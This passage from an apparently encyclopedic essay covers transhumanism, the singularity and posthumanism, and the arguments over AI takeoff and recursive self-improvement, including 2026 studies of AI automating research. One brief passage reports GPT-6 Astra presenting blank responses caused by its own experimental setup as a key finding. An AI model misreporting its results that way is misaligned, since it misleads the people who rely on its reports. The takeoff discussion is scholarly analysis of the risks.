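# The singularity, transhumanism and posthumanism in the governance of emerging technologies

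## What singularity, transhumanism and posthumanism mean, and where they came from

The singularity, transhumanism and posthumanism all concern what technology may do to human beings. The singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and restricted intelligence. Posthumanism has the least settled meaning of the three. Some writers use the word for speculation about the beings that might come after us, and others use it for criticism of the idea of "the human".

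People use these terms when they argue about how to govern emerging technologies, which are technologies so early in their development that nobody has yet seen their main effects. Legislatures and regulators govern these technologies, but so do the agencies that choose which research to fund, the engineers who write standards, and the companies that decide what to release and when.

### Transhumanism, from Huxley to Humanity+

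The wish to escape death is much older than the word "transhumanism". Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) begins with Gilgamesh, the king in Sumerian epic who finds a herb against death and loses it to a snake. It then follows the wish through the alchemists to Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher who wondered whether medicine could keep lengthening life without limit. Bostrom is a philosopher and a founder of the organised transhumanist movement, so this is an insider's account. His decision to trace the movement to Enlightenment rationalists and distance it from Nietzsche is part of his case for it.

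Julian Huxley (1887–1975), a British evolutionary biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and a supporter of eugenics, popularized the word "transhumanism". According to Ingrid Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), he sketched a new religion for the future in February 1951 and called it transhumanism. He lectured on it that year and published an essay under that title in 1957. He may not have coined the word. According to *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak think he could have come across it in the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall's writing from 1940.

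In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), Huxley compares humanity to a man appointed managing director of evolution without having applied for the job. He thinks humanity's task is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, through education, handsome towns, a population policy and "techniques of spiritual development". The essay does not mention thinking machines, and Abou Farman's encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022) points out that Huxley left out the technological speculation found in his other work. Huxley describes "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but a few lines later he promises an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's. He does not explain how both could be true. Farman finds the same double claim in later transhumanists, who present themselves as heirs of humanism and also look forward to a radical break with humanity.

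Technology entered transhumanist thought through cryonics, the practice of storing the dead at low temperature until medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, proposed it in the 1960s, and in 1972 he wrote of "transhumanity" as a goal, without mentioning Julian Huxley. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, used "transhuman" for a transitional human, someone already on the way to posthumanity. He listed signs of this transition, including prostheses, in vitro fertilisation, heavy use of telecommunications and frequent world travel. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever explained why having a nose job and flying often should bring a person closer to posthumanity.

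The movement took its present form in California in the late 1980s. Max More, a philosopher from Britain who had changed his name from O'Connor, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The Extropians' principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that More later replaced with "open society". Their email list mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom was on it, and so was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote about how to make a superhuman AI friendly to people. Critics now group Extropianism with six other outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL.

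Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted an organisation that was open to people across the political spectrum, that universities could take seriously, and that was free of the cultishness some people saw in the Extropians. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries and was run entirely by volunteers. It later became Humanity+. James Hughes, a sociologist who had done much of the organising, complained that by 2009 a libertarian leadership had replaced most of the progressives, according to an entry on transhumanism on the website Critical Posthumanism.

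Later transhumanism draws less on Huxley than the shared word suggests. Ettinger did not cite him, More says he coined the modern sense independently in a 1990 essay, and Dunér observes that contemporary transhumanists seldom discuss Huxley at length. Dunér still argues for a looser continuity. She treats transhumanism as a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that technology is to bring about and that institutions hold in place. On her account, Huxley first conceived the vision, and groups only later came to hold it and act it out together.

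### What the Transhumanist Declaration asks for

The association's founding statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), is the closest thing the movement has to a creed. Twenty-two people wrote it, including More, Pearce and Bostrom, and others have since revised it. The version that the Humanity+ board adopted in March 2009 has eight points.

The Transhumanist Declaration opens with the prospect of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth", and with the belief that most human potential is still unrealised. It then warns that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of most or all of what people value, and that "not all change is progress". It calls for research into these prospects, forums where people can discuss what to do, and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. It also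 calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or its whole future), preserve life and health, relieve grave suffering, and improve foresight and wisdom. It holds that policy should respect individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere and take account of future generations, and that moral concern should extend to all sentient beings, including animals and any future artificial minds. Only the last point is specifically about enhancement, meaning interventions intended to raise a capacity beyond what health requires. It asks that individuals have wide personal choice over aids to memory and concentration, life extension, reproductive technologies, cryonics and other such technologies.

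Half of the eight points mention risk, and the requests to government are for money and deliberation as much as for freedom from interference. The text includes no duty to enhance oneself. It also does not specify who should pay for enhancements, although Bostrom describes the transhumanist agenda as making them safely available to everyone.

In 2008, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies announced the Oxford English Dictionary's new entry for the word in *OED adds "transhumanism"*. The dictionary defines transhumanism as a belief that the human race *can* evolve beyond its current limits, especially through science and technology. The definition omits the claim that humans should do so, which is what makes transhumanism political.

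### The singularity: Good, Vinge, Kurzweil

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Neither man seems to have had thinking machines in mind. Three later writers each changed the idea, and together they gave it its current form.

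The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism for the singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and so on, in what he named an "intelligence explosion". Good favoured building such a machine, and his summary opens by stating that human survival depends on doing so early. His most famous sentence calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's history quotes the sentence without this condition, while Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, includes it.

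Vinge (1993) gave the idea its name and added the claim that people cannot foresee what comes after it. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, defines the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge, himself a novelist, had noticed that novelists who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. He also broadened the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, which might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people linked very closely to their computers, or through biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

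Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, extrapolated from the pace of technological progress to date the singularity to 2045, and he expected a happier outcome than Vinge did. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each generation of technology speeds up the making of the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Vinge thought the human era would end, whereas Kurzweil thought people would merge with their technology and the world would still be "still human" afterwards. Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he describes the event as the expansion of our brains by layers of virtual neurons in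 the cloud. He insists that the word "singularity" is a metaphor, because growth stays finite and the change only exceeds what we can now understand.

So two people who both expect a singularity may expect different things. For Vinge, greater-than-human intelligence is essential, and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches". Kurzweil's definition puts the pace of change first. A policy-maker who hears the word would benefit from asking which meaning the speaker intends.

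### Two meanings of posthumanism, and one brain implant

Transhumanists commonly use "posthuman" to mean a being that descends from humans, or that humans made, and whose capacities or nature are no longer human. Vinge means the term literally in his subtitle, which refers to surviving "the Post-Human Era". The philosophical thesis of speculative posthumanism also uses this sense, and holds that technology could produce beings so different from us that we cannot evaluate them in advance.

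Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities that rejects the picture of the human as a separate, sovereign and superior creature. It does not depend on the creation of new beings. Stefan Herbrechter, one of its theorists, defines posthumanism in his *Preface* (2025) to a collection as a movement that plays with a worldview in which humanity is no longer at the centre. Farman sets out two complaints behind the school. The first is that the supposedly universal human of European humanism was used to exclude people: men barred women from politics on the ground that women had less reason, and Europeans left African and Indigenous peoples out of their image of humanity and so felt free to enslave and exploit them. The second is that people who think of themselves as exceptions to nature feel entitled to use it up. The school still wants to keep humans in view. *Eleven Takes on Critical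 Posthumanism* (2026) combines the "decentring" of the human with a special human responsibility in the climate crisis, and a second entry at Critical Posthumanism treats as suspicious any attempt by humans to "argue themselves out of the picture" just when their own civilisation has changed the climate.

For example, a brain implant might restore a stroke patient's speech, while a more powerful one might let a healthy lawyer search a law library by thinking of a question.

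A transhumanist places spectacles, the patient's implant and the lawyer's implant on one continuum. Bostrom calls human nature "a work-in-progress", and the Declaration defends the kind of choice the lawyer has made about her own memory and concentration. For a transhumanist, the remaining questions are whether the device is safe, whether she consented freely, and how soon other people can have one.

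A bioconservative holds that we should refuse some enhancements because they threaten human nature, dignity or equality, and so distinguishes between the two operations. The patient got back what illness took from her, but the lawyer bought a capacity that no healthy person has, and her colleagues may soon have to choose between surgery and a worse career. Even if everyone could afford the device, a bioconservative may feel that something worth keeping in human thought and effort had been lost.

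A critical posthumanist doubts the assumption in both accounts that a complete, natural human being exists first and technology then improves or spoils her. In this view, the lawyer was never separate from her tools, her teachers or the firm that employs her, and the implant joins her to a manufacturer, a database and whoever owns them. The entry on transhumanism at Critical Posthumanism therefore asks whose version of enhancement this is and whose interest it serves.

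### Why governing the future takes pictures of it

Regulators of that implant will have trial results to go on. Nobody has a record of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work) or of posthuman descendants, so people who want to make rules about them have to reason from analogies, trend lines and stories. Deciding to wait also relies on an assumption, that the future will be much like the present. Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear" view and thinks it is the most important mistake forecasters make.

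Dunér observes that people can imagine the future only from their situation in the present, so their visions of it often reveal more about the present and the past. Herbrechter criticises euphoric and dystopian scenarios that deliberately mix science fact with science fiction, and suggests calling the genre "science faction". *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* goes further and treats the future as unknowable by definition.

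That last position seems too strong. Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, which didn't happen. A government reading him in 1965 had no way to tell which guess to trust.

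### Where the three meet and part

Singularity theorists and transhumanists overlap a good deal. Kurzweil is both, and he treats the two ideas as nearly the same. But Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about the singularity. Some think it is likely, while others expect that AI will never cause any very sudden change. The transhumanist goals of longer lives and better memories do not depend on an intelligence explosion.

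A person can expect a singularity without wanting one. Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever has it, and a ban only gives that advantage to someone else. He also thought that the singularity might cause human extinction, and that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He wrote that, although he was optimistic about technology, he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

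Critical posthumanists agree with transhumanists, against bioconservatives, that human nature is neither fixed nor sacred. But their view of transhumanism itself is often closer to that of bioconservatives, though for different reasons. Farman reports that some analysts regard transhumanism as "humanism on steroids", meaning that it keeps the old humanist idea of a sovereign human and adds better equipment.

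A person could also favour enhancement but oppose superintelligence. They could accept everything in the Declaration on personal choice and, because of what it says about existential risk, want governments to stop anyone from building a machine more capable than people. Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence makes this position harder to hold. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route than building a superhuman mind from nothing, and he expected it to lead to the same singularity. Someone who accepts the lawyer's implant but opposes the machine therefore has to say how far implants may go, or argue that a mind that grew out of a person would be safer than one that did not.

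## The argument that machine intelligence could take off

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and its speed would determine how long governments had to react. A takeoff lasting thirty years would leave time for trial and error, but in one lasting a few months people would have to rely on the rules and safeguards they already had. People cite Good, Vinge and Kurzweil in support of "the singularity", and all three expected dramatic change. But they made different claims for different reasons, and a reader can accept any one of the claims while rejecting the other two.

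### Three claims that share a name

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion rests on a causal mechanism now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The argument doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend, so even a century of slow progress would not refute it if AI systems eventually began doing this research.

Vinge claimed that humans cannot foresee what will happen once greater minds exist. This limit does not depend on how quickly those minds arrive, so the future after a superintelligence that took fifty years to build would be as hard to predict as the future after one that took a week.

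Kurzweil bases his law of accelerating returns on history, fitting a curve to past technology and extending it. Human engineers with ever better tools could sustain that trend, so it doesn't require Good's loop.

In 2007 Yudkowsky pointed out that these claims are in tension. Kurzweil predicts dates from one smooth curve, both before and after the arrival of superhuman machines. That is hard to reconcile with Good's claim that such machines would change what drives the curve, and harder still with Vinge's claim that nobody can forecast past them. People still confuse these meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which is roughly Kurzweil's meaning. A listener who had Good's meaning in mind would have understood him to say that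 AI had begun to build itself.

### How Kurzweil's dates have fared

Kurzweil derives his dates from his method, so the accuracy of his earlier forecasts is a partial test of it. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made bolder forecasts. It predicted that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating it to a computer, but they still typed most of it. It also predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the raw processing power of a human brain, which Kurzweil put at 20,000 trillion calculations a second. A graphics card at about that price in 2019 performed around 13 trillion, less than a thousandth as many.

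His mistaken hardware forecast is awkward for him because the curve was supposed to make cheap computing the reliable part of the prediction. Companies built capable AI anyway by spending enormous sums on data centres full of expensive chips, a route he had not stressed.

His best-known forecast, still unresolved, is that AI will reach human level by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it in writing would take it for a person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The bet sets a much harder test because it requires hours of questioning. Still, 2029 no longer looks as eccentric as it did in 2012 and 2013, when Bostrom and Vincent Müller polled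 AI researchers and the typical respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050.

Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade a similar set, and they found fewer than half true. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about Good's loop, since people did nearly all AI research throughout the period.

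### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) to make its assumptions explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises.

1. *There will be AI.* Chalmers offers two reasons. The brain is itself a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so designers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. He is relaxed about the date, and would count even a few centuries as soon enough.

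2. *If there is AI, there will be AI+.* This depends on how people make the first AI. Having children is a reliable way to create human-level intelligence, but nobody can turn it up to get something greater. Copying a brain cell by cell might have the same defect, though the copy could run faster than the original. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can push further. Companies have spent years pushing the training of neural networks further with more data, more chips and better algorithms, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

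3. *If there is AI+, there will be AI++.* A machine better than people at designing AI will design a machine better than itself, which will do the same. For this to go far, a gain in intelligence has to bring at least as large a gain in the ability to build intelligent systems. Suppose it brings only half as much. A 20% improvement then leads to one of 10%, then 5%, and the whole series stalls less than 50% above its starting point.

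Chalmers qualifies every step with the phrase "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that could stop the process, such as war, a lack of interest or a decision to prevent it. Some people now want governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Such limits would be defeaters, so someone who favours them can accept all three premises.

The premises do not determine how quickly a takeoff would happen. Chalmers discusses a calculation of its speed that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, but the next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast. The one after takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years.

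### One number decides whether growth explodes

Yudkowsky's calculation is a special case of a growth model. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose that S grows at a proportional rate of c times S to the power k:

growth rate of S = c × S^k

The constant c sets the starting pace. The exponent k is the difference between two effects. Better software provides more and better AI research labour, which speeds up progress. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. If the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, k is positive and each doubling of S takes 2^(−k) times as long as the previous one.

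If the first doubling takes 12 months and k is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within 41 months, by which time S would be infinite. Growth is steady if k is 0 and keeps slowing down if k is −0.5.

| k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time to grow a thousandfold (ten doublings) |
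|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 3 months | about 40 months |
| 0 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times | 48 months | about 75 years |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so a positive k must fall at some point. The model can describe how an explosion starts but not where it stops. It also shows that Chalmers's third premise leaves open whether an explosion happens at all. If each generation of AI improves on the last by the same percentage and takes the same time to build, k is 0 and there is no explosion. If the researchers also speed up, as Yudkowsky assumes, k is 1.

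Working out which row of the table we are in requires an estimate of the returns to AI research. Economists usually estimate the ratio of the two effects, and a ratio above 1 is equivalent to a k above 0. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth judged from past efficiency gains in AI software that the ratio could well be above 1. But companies were adding people and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the people contributed to those gains.

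A newer estimate, by contrast, suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports an estimate by Tom Cunningham and colleagues that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, must add about 17% to research effort before progress sustains itself. From the speed-ups that AI developers report, they put the actual figure at about 9%. But they counted only the research work that AI does with a given amount of computing, and left out any gain from choosing better experiments.

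### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case against the intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks a prediction of such fast growth, sustained over many orders of magnitude, needs far more evidence than its defenders have offered. They can answer that policy-makers don't need to believe in an explosion to prepare for one, since a one-in-ten chance might be enough, and many experts have put it higher. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29% called the intelligence explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and half thought it unlikely. The defenders' answer supports precaution, but it doesn't address Thorstad's objection about the evidence.

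Thorstad's strongest evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, an AI twice as good may face problems more than twice as hard.

But the chip figures also support a reply to Thorstad. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold, which is about four doublings, while chip density doubled roughly twenty times. Chips don't do research, but if every doubling of chip density had also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the research, and progress would have accelerated. Supporters of the intelligence explosion expect AI to be the first technology for which something like this is true. The chip record therefore does not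 settle the matter in Thorstad's favor, although it covers only one industry, and a rather exceptional one.

He also argues that machine performance has risen slowly compared with the computing power behind it. For example, decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But this comparison depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Neither scale is the true one, which is a problem for both sides, because "intelligence grew tenfold" has no definite meaning until someone says what they are measuring. Software efficiency is a better quantity for the growth model because people can measure it, but nobody knows how much efficiency it takes to get from a good AI researcher to something beyond human understanding.

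Thorstad's remaining worry about growth itself is physical limits. Chips can get only so small, and they need energy and materials. Everyone in the debate accepts that growth ends somewhere, but a defender of takeoff needs to show only that there is room for the first several doublings. A thousandfold improvement would be enough to worry a government. Thorstad can fairly reply that many descriptions of superintelligence assume much more than that.

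### Can researchers run out of chips?

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks has become the main economic objection to a fast takeoff. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests require chips. If a project takes ten weeks, six of them spent waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would still need six weeks, and so would a million copies of it. New chips and power stations take years to build, so on this view software progress cannot outpace hardware for long.

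Believers in a fast takeoff reply that researchers can get more from the chips they have by trying ideas on small models before large ones, stopping failing experiments early, and skipping experiments whose results they can predict. Early estimates conflict on whether these methods can replace additional chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies and found that labour could readily substitute for computing under one reasonable set of assumptions, and hardly at all under another.

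If better judgement can produce more progress from a fixed supply of chips, the skill to watch is what researchers call taste, or knowing which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

### What AI could do in research by late 2026

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, built TasteVal to measure the experimental part of taste on its own. They split each project between two AI agents. The model under test plays the Researcher, which designs experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments and reports the results. The eight tasks, which include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, are secret so that no model can train on them. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip.

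Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the Researcher's role with the same Coder and the same budget, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task set the standard, and a model that reaches that score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human.

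Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good the final result was once a model had used its full budget, and found no acceleration. Final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. New models reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors did, which looks at first like the start of Good's loop, but their final scores have not improved correspondingly. The time saved matters for the compute bottleneck, but the final score matters more for the idea that AI will soon make discoveries beyond human reach.

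The study's check for originality is hard to interpret. An AI grader compared 540 of the models' chosen entries with the published literature and found no genuinely new component in any of them, nor in roughly 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts' entries, graded on the same scale, contained none either. Most of them, like those of the better model runs, combined known techniques in a new way. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for people or models to invent a new component.

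Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which bears directly on whether more thinking can substitute for more chips. The model began writing down numerical predictions in advance and used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher cost. The interval around the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it includes the possibility of no gain.

All eight tasks have a quick and reliable score, which is rare in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by half or a little more, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also saw the models misjudge evidence in a way the best experts did not. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.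 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

To estimate what these results would mean for takeoff if they carried over to the leading laboratories, Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement they found into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The chance that better taste alone would set off an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes, among other things, that skill at picking problems improves as fast as skill at picking experiments.

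They also added taste to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which had come out below the threshold. Progress then became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, provided that AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, progress was self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and once experiments took more than about 30% of spending, it wasn't self-sustaining at all. The result depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people, so the remaining human share of the work deserves at least as much attention as the average speed-up.

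Choosing which problems to work on may well be the part of research that stays human longest. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers over 92 pairs. They estimate that human researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model could be right when it disagrees with the experts, and the test cannot detect that.

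Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also found the models weakest at work without a clear score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the group's own work week and graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of their outputs would have needed to be revised or rejected.

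One failure is especially relevant to automated research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A human supervisor would catch this error, but in a fully automated loop the next experiment would build on it.

Tests of newer models in November led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that top Epoch's general index, and none reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. Individual tasks can still be automated abruptly.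 By October Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test and begun handing the job to AI, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

Evidence from inside the companies is more dramatic but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet", they write, and they add that it is not inevitable. They report that the average Anthropic engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. They also report that the length of software tasks Claude models can complete, measured by the time the tasks take a person, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. Drawing on the same account, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes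 more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

But code is only an input to research. Eight times as much code could mean eight times as many experiments, or a lot of software that nobody would previously have bothered to write. Anthropic also sells the product that writes the code. The figures are good evidence that AI now does much of the routine labour of AI development, but they don't show how much faster the models improve as a result, and k depends on that. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

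### Whether institutions would set the pace

Even if Clark is right, hospitals, courts and schools would not immediately work differently once a machine had trained its successor. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) base their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on this gap between what AI can do and what it changes. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will.

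Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier form of the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They meant that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are, in contrast to utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as something like a separate species. Some readers misunderstood the word "normal", so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

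The "missing quadrant" is part of a chart with two scales: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Few people take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in this quadrant. Many AI chief executives take only the power seriously and talk as if superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism, and they note that some of the industry's fiercest critics share it, since those critics put their hopes in slowing the technology down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously, treating today's professions and rules as fixed and wanting technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think slowing things down can provide useful time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as in resistance to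 self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the position with medicine. A determinist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that discovering drugs was never the bottleneck, because clinical trials take years for reasons of safety and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck, but they also want to ask whether simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They take the same attitude to risk. They regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, as one defence among several, and resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, as the most neglected.

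They take recursive self-improvement more seriously than their opponents sometimes assume, and they want to test for it. But they think most existing tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their CRUX project, they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The difference between the TasteVal and Epoch results fits their view well.

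Kapoor and colleagues' account of bottlenecks is much more persuasive about AI's effects on society than about takeoff. An AI company needs no clinical trial before it uses one model to build the next. It owns the chips and employs the researchers, and its staff have taken up AI faster than almost anyone. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about how slowly hospitals adopt AI while Good is right about how quickly laboratories could improve it, and a very capable system might exist for years in a society that had barely adjusted to its predecessors. Slow institutions also delay benefits more reliably than harms, because hospitals wait for approval before using a new tool and criminals don't. This is one reason to take Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience seriously, even if you reject the rest of their position.

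People may also react long before any threshold is reached. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises forecasters who leave this out. He cites a model of self-improving AI that assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He compares such reactions to a bank run, in which depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. By a "social singularity" he means a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, whether or not one ever occurs. The growth model also omits these reactions. Its constant c depends on how much money and how many chips people give to AI research. Investors who expect a takeoff will raise it, while frightened voters may force it down.

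## The arguments for and against enhancing human beings

Transhumanists have to defend enhancement on its own merits, whether or not machine intelligence advances rapidly. They rely mostly on three claims: no moral line separates therapy from enhancement, people have a right to alter their own bodies, and ageing is harmful in the same way as disease. Each claim has a modest version that few people would deny and a bolder one that needs much more argument.

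### Therapy, the body and ageing

Growth hormone is a good test of the claim about therapy. American doctors have prescribed it since the 1980s to children whose bodies make too little of it, but it also makes healthy children taller. Two boys may both be on course to grow to only five feet two, one because he lacks the hormone and the other because his parents are short. They will face the same prejudice, and the same injections would help both. A doctor who treats only the first boy is going by the cause of his shortness, not how much it will hurt him. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) reports that by 1996, 40% of prescriptions were for unapproved uses, such as treating short children with no medical problem. The regulator later approved the hormone for healthy children in the shortest 1%.

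Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama both oppose enhancement but treat this case as a real difficulty. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) accepts that new treatments could enhance people as easily as cure them.

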